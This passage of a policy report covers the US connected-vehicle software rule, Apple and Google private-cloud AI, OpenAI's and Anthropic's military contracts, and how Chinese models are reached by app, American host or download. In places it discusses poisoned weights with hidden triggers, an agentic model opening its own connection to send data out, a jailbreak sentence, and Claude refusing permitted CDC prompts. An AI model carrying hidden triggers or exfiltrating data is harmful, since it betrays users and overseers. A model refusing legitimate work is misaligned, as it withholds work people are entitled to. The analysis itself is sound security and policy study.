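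Code written before 17 March 2026 is also exempt, as long as no company tied to a foreign adversary maintains or alters it after that date. Carmakers had argued that they could not trace every author of programs built up over many years, and the delay gave them time to bring maintenance in-house. The exemption comes closer than any other part of the rule to regulating the link to the supplier, because two identical copies of an old Chinese program can have different legal status depending on whether an American company maintains the code or the original author still sends patches.

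### Data out and commands in

The rule's reasoning starts with the telematics control unit, which collects and transmits data from a car's sensors, such as location, speed and sometimes the driver's voice. A supplier with access to this data from many cars could track police or military fleets, or map power stations and bridges. Someone who can send software to a car over the same connection might be able to disable its brakes or stop its engine, and doing this to many cars at once could block the roads around a port. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Chinese and Russian law can force companies to help with such surveillance or sabotage, and China also requires firms to report security flaws to the authorities before fixing them.

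BIS had better evidence that data could reach China than that cars could be sabotaged remotely. It found a Chinese carmaker whose American privacy policy says customers' data may go to headquarters in China. One commenter called the threats of remote sabotage hypothetical, and BIS acknowledged that many of the risks were "forward-looking". It cited researchers who had taken over a car's connectivity system and could then control functions such as acceleration, but they got in by tampering with the voltage of a processor. Their work shows what malicious software could do once installed, but offers little evidence of how easily someone could install it remotely.

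The SolarWinds attack is the stronger precedent. Russian intelligence hid malware in an update to the company's network software, affecting more than 18,000 users who trusted the company, including nine US government agencies. But SolarWinds is American and would have passed the ownership test, so a remote link can be dangerous whoever owns the supplier. The argument for singling out Chinese and Russian suppliers is that their governments could order them to send a malicious update, without having to break in first.

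### A recall without a garage

The same link lets a carmaker repair cars it has already sold. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there, because its Autopilot driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, had been investigating crashes involving the system. That same week, Tesla began sending the remedy, extra alerts and checks on the driver, as an over-the-air software update. In a conventional recall, each owner has to take the car to a dealer, and many never do.

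Judged by speed and the share of copies reached, this was about as revocable as a product in private hands can be. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was good enough, because cars that had received the update were still crashing. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. The link allowed the company to deliver the fix quickly, but the company still had to design an effective one and make sure it stayed in use.

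A carmaker that can remotely restrict a steering feature in two million cars could also send those cars harmful software, because both require permission to change the cars' software. Security engineering can limit this power, for example by requiring a second party to approve each update, but remote repair requires someone to have it. The US rule therefore lets Ford and Tesla keep their remote connections to cars and regulates who may have such access.

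China is making connectivity compulsory for new cars with smart driver assistance. Kong (2026), in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*, reported that these cars will have to record data, allow constant safety monitoring and accept remote management. This policy is compatible with the American one, despite the apparent contrast, because each government accepts remote access to cars on its roads if it trusts the company with that access or can give it orders.

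### The rule in December 2026

The software ban has begun to affect what Americans can buy. In *Polestar Barred from U.S. Market Under Connected Vehicle Rule*, Brown (2026) reported in June that Polestar, a Swedish brand controlled by China's Geely, cannot sell new cars in the United States from model year 2027, though its existing customers keep access to its service network. The ban affects American companies too. Ford asked for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV it builds in China. The problem is that the car has software installed in China, according to Bea (2026) in *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned*. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) described several manufacturers rushing to get approval for models that had been on sale for years.

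The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Connected Vehicles* confirms that the rule exempts cars already on the road. A Polestar sold in 2025 can therefore keep its connection, although a new one cannot enter the market. The exemption spares owners and lets their cars keep receiving security updates, but the original hazard remains for as long as those cars are driven.

The rule's definition still excludes heavier vehicles. In January 2025, BIS called the danger from Chinese systems in trucks and buses "grave" and said it would propose a separate rule for them within months. It also left open the possibility of later regulating sensors and the cloud services that support self-driving cars. The power behind the rule extends beyond vehicles. In 2024, BIS used it to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States.

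Congress may soon go further. On 2 December 2026, two lawmakers from each party announced a House–Senate agreement on the Connected Vehicle Security Act. The bill would ban the import, production, sale and resale of vehicles and connected technology tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea (Vimal, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*, 2026). The ban would start in 2027 for vehicles and software and in 2030 for hardware, much like the existing rule (EconoTimes, *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible*, 2026). It would last until at least 2042, and Commerce could extend it five years at a time (Stumpf, *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*). The House plans to vote in the week of 7 December under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. As of 4 December, neither chamber had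 passed the bill (IANS, *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles*, 2026).

Ownership is the most contested part of the bill. The July version set ownership thresholds that could cover carmakers based outside China (Yu, 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*). That month Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that the bill needed substantial revision (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*). Under the present rule, officials can treat companies with similar owners differently. Stumpf's outlet, InsideEVs, reports that the government let Volvo, another Geely brand, keep selling cars.

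The bill's supporters also raise concerns well beyond remote access. In the Select Committee on the CCP's announcement, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar called Chinese cars "rolling data collection devices" but also warned that they would undercut American manufacturers. A carmaker that cut every link to China could resolve the security concern and still face the economic one, because securing the connection does nothing about cheap competition. Lawmakers could easily bring the same mix of motives to AI rules aimed at foreign suppliers.

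### From cars to models

The comparison works best for a hybrid AI product from a supplier the government distrusts. Suppose a Chinese company sells Americans a home assistant that runs a small model on the device and sends harder requests to servers in China. Those requests would include private conversations, and the servers would send back replies and updates. If the assistant can open files, send messages or unlock doors, an instruction hidden in a reply could do serious damage. BIS's methods would work well here. It could ban the product, or allow it only if a trusted company ran the servers and approved the updates, and outside auditors checked that this was happening. But the car rule would need a large addition to cover cloud infrastructure, which it leaves out, because the most capable model in a hybrid AI system is usually in the cloud.

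Some people want to apply the same legal authority to Chinese models hosted on American clouds, a harder case because the cloud provider controls the connection.

The comparison is much weaker for a downloaded model. When a hospital runs GLM-5.3 on its own sealed servers, Z.ai receives no data from it and cannot send it commands. The car rule's exclusions are inconsistent when applied to such a model. It would fail the open-source test if Z.ai has not published all the training data. The exemption for older code covers software that its Chinese author can no longer alter, which is true of every downloaded copy, but only if the code dates from before March 2026. Some carmakers asked BIS to let them make a banned supplier's software acceptable by buying it outright, and BIS was willing to consider this case by case. Someone who downloads weights is in roughly the same position as such a buyer.

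A downloaded model could still contain something harmful. BIS made this point about self-driving software, which often relies on neural networks. Nobody can find the line of code that determines how such a system will react, so a saboteur could corrupt its training data to make it fail in one particular situation. A language model could be sabotaged in the same way, and disconnecting it from the developer would not remove the flaw. If the model also operates as an agent on a networked computer, it might open its own connection and send data out. Testing the weights and restricting what the model can reach would address these dangers more directly than a ban based on the developer's nationality, although testers can miss a trigger they don't know to look for.

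Enforcement would also be harder. Cars pass through ports and dealerships and carry identification numbers, so BIS could put the duties on a manageable number of importers and manufacturers. Model weights can be downloaded from abroad, with no importer to file a declaration. A similar rule could reach phone makers that build a Chinese model into their products, or companies that host one commercially, but it would have little effect on a programmer who runs one on a laptop.

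The legal basis might not hold for a ban on chatbots either. BIS defended the car rule by arguing that it regulates what software does, not expression. Chatbots produce essays, stories and political arguments, so banning one would invite the objection that the ban restricts information, which IEEPA protects. IEEPA also requires a foreign interest in the property being regulated. BIS counts a continuing licence or a duty to supply updates as such an interest, but the licence may be the only foreign interest in downloaded weights.

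Finally, the car rule protects owners and the public from suppliers, while other laws deal with people who drive drunk or use a car as a weapon. Much of the concern about powerful AI, however, is about users. With Fable 5, for example, officials feared what people might get a trusted American company's model to do. In such cases the remote link is mainly a safeguard, because it lets the provider notice misuse and stop it. Removing the link would protect a hospital from a hostile supplier, but no provider could then notice or stop a criminal using the same model to attack the hospital.

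## Phones and private clouds that hide requests from the operator

A remote connection helps a provider notice misuse only if the provider can read what is sent over it. Apple and Google have each built a cloud service for phones, and they say their own staff cannot read the requests it handles. Both companies can still change the software or shut the service down, and outsiders can check much of how it works. But if someone uses one of these services to plan a fraud, there should be no log of the requests for anyone to search.

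### What stays on the phone

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's devices, uses small models on the device and larger ones on servers. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's technical account of the server system it introduced in 2024, explains that the phone handles a request itself when it can and sends it to a server when it needs a larger model. Apple does not give an exact threshold. The phone's software makes the choice before any data leaves, because the request already specifies the model.

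In June 2026 Apple added a second cloud for the hardest jobs, such as complex reasoning and tasks in which the model operates other software. These run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple also built its new models using the technology behind Google's Gemini, but the new Siri is not Gemini itself (Lovejoy, *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, 2026).

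Google's Pixel phones divide the work in a similar way. In July 2026 Google released a version of its open-weight Gemma 4 for the chip inside Pixels. A Pixel 10 can now handle tasks such as trip planning, recipe suggestions and smart home controls offline, according to Bonggolto (2026) in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*. Features that need a larger model can use Google's counterpart to Apple's service, Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own chips.

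### Following one request

Suppose someone asks an iPhone to draft a letter to their landlord using six months of emails about a broken boiler, and the phone needs a server's help. Ordinary end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, would stop the server from reading the emails, but the model needs the plain text. Apple therefore treats a few specific servers as the recipient and makes it very hard for them to pass the text on.

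The phone first hides the user's identity. It attaches a single-use credential made with blind signatures, a technique that lets Apple sign a token without seeing it. The credential proves that the request is legitimate without revealing who sent it. The request also travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. A load balancer, the machine that spreads work among servers, then gives the phone a short list of servers that are probably free. The load balancer receives nothing that identifies the user, so an attacker who had broken into one server could not easily steer a chosen person's requests there.

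Next, before sending any emails, the phone checks each server's software through remote attestation. The server's security hardware computes a fingerprint of the software the server is running, a short code that would change if anyone altered the software. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that nobody can extract. The phone then compares the fingerprint with a public log of approved releases. Apple can add entries to this log but cannot remove any undetected. The phone sends the emails only if the fingerprint is in the log and the server has a valid certificate, and it first encrypts them so that only the servers on its short list can open them.

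The server decrypts the request, drafts the letter, returns it and deletes the data. It also encrypts its storage with a random key that it never saves and replaces at every restart, so any data left behind by mistake becomes unreadable after a restart.

Apple left out the tools that administrators normally use to look inside a running server. There is no remote login, debugging tool or general-purpose logging, only a fixed set of measurements that Apple has reviewed in advance. Even during an outage, an engineer cannot open the server and read what it is working on.

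| Party | Can see where the request came from | Can read the request |
|---|---|---|
| Outside relay | Yes | No |
| Apple's load balancer | No | No, only details such as which model it needs |
| Server that answers | No | Yes, until it has answered |
| Apple's administrators | No | No |

### Google's version

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes many of the same features, including outside relays, anonymous tokens, deletion when the session ends and no administrator access to user data. The servers handle requests inside enclaves, areas of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else running on it.

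At launch, the main difference between Google's system and Apple's was who checked the servers. The security company NCC Group, which Google hired to review its system, describes the process in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025). The phone encrypts its data with a key built into its software. Google's internal key store decrypts that data only for a server that another internal system, Borg Prime, has approved after examining the server's attestation. The phone therefore depended on Google's judgement of the server, whereas an iPhone compares the server with a public log. Google also published only the fingerprints of its server programs, which let researchers confirm that two copies are identical but don't show what the programs do.

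In September 2026, Google opened the system further by publishing a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*. Phones will be able to verify that the software is authentic before sending personal data.

### What outsiders can check

A researcher can download Apple's server software, run it in a simulated server on a Mac and confirm that its fingerprint is in the log. Apple pays rewards to people who report serious flaws. It publishes the source code of only some security-critical parts, so researchers have to work out the rest from the finished programs. Apple may also take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a harmful version could serve phones for weeks before any outsider examined it, although the log would preserve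 the evidence that Apple had approved it.

Attestation shows which software a server is running, but that software may still have security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) covers a similar system, which Meta built so that AI could summarise encrypted messages without Meta reading them. The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In Google's system, Anderson and colleagues found a timing weakness in the relay that might identify particular users under certain conditions. They rated it hard to exploit, and Google replied that the volume of traffic from other users hides the signal.

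The hardware is much harder for outsiders to check. A chip's designer can build in a hidden way for data to get out. Computing on encrypted data would remove this risk, but current methods can handle only simple tasks, and running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. Anderson and colleagues concluded that user data could leak only if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". That protects users well against a rogue employee, but much less against the company itself or a government that can give it orders.

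Apple's customers face the same limit, because Apple designs the original servers' chips, approves their software and writes the phone software that does the checking. Apple tries to compensate by photographing server components at high resolution during manufacturing and having an outside observer monitor the checks before a server enters service. It also publishes regular reports in which its management vouches for the controls over how it prepares and verifies servers. Apple keeps a ledger of every server at Google. For components that could leak data if someone tampered with them, it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors' hardware, so a single dishonest vendor should not be able to fake the result.

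### Hosted but unobserved

If a researcher reported the odd sentence that stops a model from refusing, Apple could write a filter, log a new release and install it on every server. It could also shut the whole service down, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Private Cloud Compute is about as revocable as any other hosted system, and outsiders can audit its software better than most. But Apple could not discover the sentence in its own records, count how often people had used it or identify them. A search warrant for past requests should turn up nothing either.

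The operator can still control access, but only before the user sends a request. In Google's design, a separate server identifies the device, limits its use of the service and issues the anonymous token. Google could therefore refuse tokens to a stolen phone or to one sending thousands of requests an hour. It could not refuse them because of what the owner had asked, since the server that identifies the device never receives the questions.

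Private processing can still include filtering. Anderson and colleagues describe "AI Safety Modules" that run inside Google's protected system and check each response against Google's policies before it reaches the phone. This lets Google block instructions for making a poison without any employee reading them. But Google says no user data leaves the protected environment unless the user intends it to, so the filter cannot report the user.

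It also can't compare requests from different people, so it would probably miss an attack split into harmless-looking requests from several accounts. At most, Google could collect statistics. It already has a method for calculating totals from private data, which adds random noise so that nobody can pick out an individual. These totals might show a sudden rise in blocked responses, but they wouldn't identify the people responsible.

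### When the phone stays offline

A model that runs on a phone is even harder for the company to observe or recall. Apple's on-device models and Google's Gemini Nano are closed, but their weights are stored on the user's phone. When the phone answers a question by itself, it does not have to send the company anything. Apple says it has no privileged access to customers' devices and could not, for example, turn off an iPhone's passcode.

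A phone that never connects to the internet can't receive an update to correct a faulty model, so the model keeps running for as long as the phone works. The company can put some pressure on owners by refusing cloud requests from phones that lack the update. Most owners would install it to keep their cloud features, but someone who wants only the flawed local model loses nothing by staying offline. Anyone who manages to extract the weights can also run them on other hardware, where the company can't update them. The danger is limited for now because a model that fits on a phone is far weaker than the best hosted ones.

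Google is also making the phone itself more private. In October, *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) introduced AISeal, which runs sensitive AI work in an isolated compartment on the device. Personal data there should stay protected even if an attacker takes over the whole operating system. The isolation would presumably also hide the work from monitoring software that an employer or parent had installed.

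### The services in late 2026

The new Siri sends considerably more work to Apple's private cloud. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, counted five new models in the June announcement. Apple said it would phase in the protections on Google's servers during the summer preview, so early users may not have had all of them. It promised outside researchers tools and access to live servers, and said it would release details of the research programme and an updated security guide later in the year. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple adds new popup for AI features*, reported that in July Apple added a pop-up for features that send data to Google's cloud. Pixel owners can look up requests to Private AI Compute in their phone's network logs.

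Google plans to drop one of the simplest protections, erasing all data from the server when a task ends. Under the September plan, Private AI Compute will store a user's context encrypted, with the keys held only on the user's devices. An enclave will unlock the data briefly for each request. Google describes possible future uses, such as viewing assembly instructions through smart glasses and later opening them on a laptop. Stored history is a more valuable target than data that disappears within seconds. It could also let an automated filter consider a user's earlier requests, though still not those of other users.

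Similar protection is reaching businesses. In September the Canadian company Cohere said that neither it nor the cloud provider could see what customers send to its Model Vault service (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can confirm it keeps no logs. Hiding requests matters more here than on phones, because business customers can usually ask a hosted model anything, while many phone features only summarise a message or rewrite a paragraph.

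### Privacy against misuse detection

The case for hiding requests from the operator is that they can contain private information, and almost all the customers who send them have done nothing wrong. Google's list of such information includes audio, the contents of the screen and messages that were end-to-end encrypted until the assistant needed them. If the operator can read all this, so can anyone who steals an administrator's password. Ordinary accidents can also expose it, as when a load balancer records thousands of requests while engineers are fixing a fault, an example Apple gives. A written promise not to keep data offers little protection, because the company can break it by mistake or quietly change it, and customers have no way to find out.

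However, a provider that keeps no records cannot connect related requests, investigate after an attack or ban the attacker. It also learns less about its own product and depends entirely on outsiders to report flaws, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. These limits matter more as assistants start to act for people. If a model begins sending money to the wrong accounts, the operator may hear of it only from the victims.

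For today's phone assistants, the case for privacy is stronger than the case for letting the operator see requests. The data is unusually intimate, and a criminal gains little from using a phone's writing tools when capable open-weight models are free to download. The balance changes for a service that gives anonymous customers unrestricted access to a model as good at hacking as Mythos, because filtering each answer separately would miss too much misuse.

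One compromise would let the enclave report a narrow class of extreme cases to the provider. One objection is that governments would press to widen that class. Apple's design partly addresses this, because changing the reporting code would require a new entry in the public log, and researchers could eventually inspect the software. Users would still have to trust the companies, and the governments with authority over them, to respond to what the researchers found.

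Lawmakers would need to be careful about which duties they impose on "hosted" services. Apple and Google could easily meet a duty to be able to stop a service within an hour, but a duty to keep reviewable records of requests would require them to remove the protection that makes these services worth having.

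## Military contracts and the cloud-only condition

Apple and Google chose to build clouds in which they can't read their customers' requests. On a classified military network, the customer can keep the developer from reading its requests. This became important in February 2026, when Anthropic fell out with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) over what the military could do with Claude. OpenAI then announced its own agreement, in which it relies on cloud-only deployment as a safeguard. This condition is a real obstacle to building OpenAI's models into a weapon that must work without a connection, but it does much less to keep them from choosing targets and nothing to prevent mass surveillance.

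### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to Scientific American, it was the first large language model to operate inside classified systems, on a platform run by Palantir. In March 2025 the defence department began using Claude Gov, a family of models for national security work. The usage policy for these models came to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

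In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive gave a different reason for each in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, mostly because he thought current models were not reliable enough to power them. He wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

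Department spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by DW, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, they were mainly arguing about who decides. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), he gave missile defence as a case that needs automation, and an incoming missile leaves no time for such a call. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the department's last offer included "legalese" that would let officials disregard the safeguards at will.

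On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. Anthropic replied that the law let Hegseth restrict the use of Claude only in the department's own contracts. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours.

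### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It describes the arrangement as "a cloud-only deployment, with a safety stack that we run". The safety stack includes classifiers, which OpenAI can update. OpenAI does not supply models for edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as those inside drones. OpenAI says this architecture, with help from its security-cleared staff, lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses the red lines.

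The contract clauses that OpenAI published are weaker than its red lines. They permit "all lawful purposes" and prohibit using its AI to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The policy they cite, Directive 3000.09, sets conditions for autonomous weapons but does not ban them. If the department decided that a particular weapon needed no human control, this clause would not stop it from using the AI to direct that weapon. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if they change later, but the published text attaches a date only to the directive, not to the wording on human control. The red line on autonomous weapons therefore depends heavily on the deployment architecture.

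After critics objected that the deal still left room for domestic surveillance, OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March. The new language prohibits intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", and it covers personal data that the government buys, which was Amodei's example. The department's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. When Axios reported the changes, the two sides had not yet formally signed them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the original deal was "definitely rushed" (Ha, *OpenAI reveals more details about its agreement with the Pentagon*). The amendment did not change the cloud-only condition.

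### Why some weapons can't depend on a server

OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would require a model on the device. A small drone attacking tanks may have one second at the end of its flight to tell a tank from a tractor, and the enemy can jam its radio link at that point. A drone flying at 30 metres a second also travels 60 metres during a two-second wait for a response from a data centre. A drone that has to work under these conditions must carry its own model.

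Under the cloud-only condition, the department has no OpenAI weights to put on a drone. This is a stronger barrier than a promise because it doesn't rely on anyone catching a violation, but it lasts only as long as the department can't copy the weights from the servers. The condition restricts only OpenAI's technology, so the military could still build with another company's model or an open-weight one.

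### What a hosted model can still do

Many weapons can operate over a remote connection. *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (Dorf on Law, 2026) points out that the United States already has remote-controlled weapons, namely drones. If a connection is good enough for a distant pilot, a hosted model could take over some or all of the pilot's decisions. A missile-defence site may even have a cable to a data centre. A large hosted model might be too slow for missile defence today, but then the protection comes from its slowness rather than the cloud-only condition, and engineers are trying to make models faster.

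Anthropic had already turned down a similar cloud-only compromise, according to Hvylya, citing The Atlantic. The company reasoned that the boundary between cloud and edge had become "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can now communicate through mesh networks, in which machines relay each other's messages, and these networks can include cloud data centres. The military has a strong incentive to keep drones connected to the most powerful models for as long as it can. A drone could carry only a simple steering program and receive its targets from a hosted OpenAI model until its connection was jammed, so the model would decide what the drone attacked without being on the device.

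A model can also shape an attack long before anyone launches a weapon. Suppose an analyst asks it to rank 400 buildings by how likely they are to be command posts, and an officer approves the top 50 in ten minutes, or 12 seconds per building. The officer has approved every strike, but the model's ranking has in effect determined the targets. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the rewriting of Directive 3000.09, discusses this kind of danger in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, which treats generals trusting their dashboards too much as a greater risk than killer drones.

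The cloud-only condition is irrelevant to surveillance, because searching millions of location records is ordinary data-centre work that requires neither a field device nor an answer within a second. The only protections are the contract's wording and OpenAI's ability to notice a breach.

### What the developer can see

The department used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, and according to Lin's order, it was undisputed that Anthropic's role ended with supplying the model. Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. A monitor scored each prompt for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The company told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from its commercial customers within hours, which it could not have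 done with Claude Gov.

Without logs, Anthropic could learn how the military used Claude only from other people. Scientific American covered reports that the military had used Claude through Palantir in the January 2026 raid in Venezuela. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to one of the department's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or something else. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

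OpenAI should be able to see more if it runs the safety stack as it describes, but outsiders can't confirm that it does. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public has to take OpenAI's word for the protections, much of it given in executives' social media posts. OpenAI's announcement also leaves open whether the classifiers' findings can leave the classified network. Cleared employees may see the findings there, but they can't lawfully publish classified evidence of a violation, and the government being monitored can withdraw their clearances.

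Even someone who can read every request may not know what it is for. A classifier can't tell from a request to identify the vehicles in a photograph whether an officer will check the answer or a program will pass it straight to a missile. Likewise, a list of phone locations may not show whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans at a protest.

### Limits on use and limits on architecture

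Anthropic's two restrictions were limits on use. Lin's order called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. OpenAI set limits on use and one limit on deployment architecture.

| | Anthropic's limits on use | OpenAI's cloud-only limit, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can verify it | The department, which can see the prompts | OpenAI, which knows whether it has supplied a model for field devices |
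| Who can change it | Both parties, by amending the contract; no technical barrier stops the department from ignoring it | Both parties, by a new agreement; the department can't install weights it doesn't have |
| What happens on breach | Anthropic can end the contract if it finds out, but installed models keep working | OpenAI can end the contract and, if it controls the servers, cut off the service |

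The architectural limit is easier to verify because it concerns OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI can be certain that it never delivered weights for a drone, but it may not know whether drones are receiving targets from its hosted model. The limit also offers less protection against the government as a whole than against a single military unit that breaks the rules. Before designating Anthropic a risk, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. A government that tried this could also demand weights for use in the field.

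Developers can build a third kind of limit into the model through training. A trained refusal stays with the weights and works without any link to the developer, but it can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this.

The more power a developer has to enforce its limits, the more easily it can interrupt a military operation. The department made this argument against Anthropic in a memo of 2 March, in which Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic then produced evidence that it had no such access. The government's lawyers responded that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that Anthropic might poison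 a future version of the model. This is possible in principle, but the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Lin also noted that many defence software vendors could attempt the same thing.

Meanwhile, the department was accepting a safety stack that OpenAI runs and can update, which would give OpenAI more influence over a live operation than Anthropic had. The department probably accepted this because OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes", so it did not expect OpenAI to use that power against a lawful operation. Its decision is hard to reconcile with a fear of remote control.

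### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the courts have disagreed. On 27 August, Lin struck down the designation under the first law, a procurement statute aimed at sabotage by adversaries. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected for the America First Policy Institute that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

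On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the two judges in the majority had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That is true of every large language model, including OpenAI's. The worry about sudden shutdowns applies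 more strongly to a service whose developer runs the safety controls than to a model its developer can't reach.

The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while the wider bans remain blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. Despite the dispute, one of the department's own agencies, the NSA, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos by around April, according to news reports cited in Lin's order.

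## Chinese models reached by app, by American host and by download

The Pentagon treated Claude as a supply-chain risk although Anthropic could not reach the copies it had delivered. Chinese AI models raise a similar problem throughout the American economy, because people can use the same model with or without a live connection to China. Critics usually warn that private data may reach the Chinese government, that someone may change or switch off the model remotely, that the weights may contain hidden behaviour, and that the safeguards may be too weak. Running the model on American machines largely prevents data leaks and remote interference, but does not by itself fix hidden behaviour or weak safeguards.

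Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, put Chinese models at 1% of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 and 30% by the end of 2025. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation based partly on documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track.

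### One start-up, three routes

Suppose a start-up in Ohio wants a DeepSeek model to help its programmers. The quickest way is to use DeepSeek's own chat app or API. Each request sends relevant parts of the start-up's code, and often the earlier conversation, to servers in China. A single request to DeepSeek's V3 model can hold up to 100,000 words, according to Fedasiuk. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to help with state intelligence work, so the government could demand the code, and the start-up would probably never know. Fedasiuk gives no example of this happening. DeepSeek could also change the model overnight or close the start-up's account.

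If the start-up instead uses an American host such as Fireworks, DeepSeek receives no data and cannot alter the model. A Chinese developer may still have some commercial leverage, because the House Homeland Security Committee says new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements. The host can withdraw the model at any time, and the American government could press it to do so.

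The start-up also has to make sure that its supplier runs the model in the United States. Some companies build apps that forward requests to servers in China because it is cheaper, a practice Fedasiuk calls common and growing. Someone who uses an app with an American name may therefore be sending data to China without realising it.

Finally, the start-up can download the weights and run them on its own servers. If those servers are offline, no data reaches China and nobody else can withdraw the model. But the start-up has to handle security itself, beginning with the download. Fedasiuk reports that by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had identified more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. That count was not limited to Chinese models, so it is a reason to scan every download.

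| Danger | DeepSeek's own app or API | American host | User's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaches China | Yes, with every request | No, unless the host or an app forwards it | No, unless software on a connected machine sends it |
| Someone else changes or stops the model | DeepSeek can, at any time | The host can; DeepSeek cannot | Nobody can |
| Hidden behaviour in the weights | Possible; DeepSeek can also change the answers directly | Possible; outsiders can test the published weights | Possible; the user can test and retrain the model but may miss a secret trigger |
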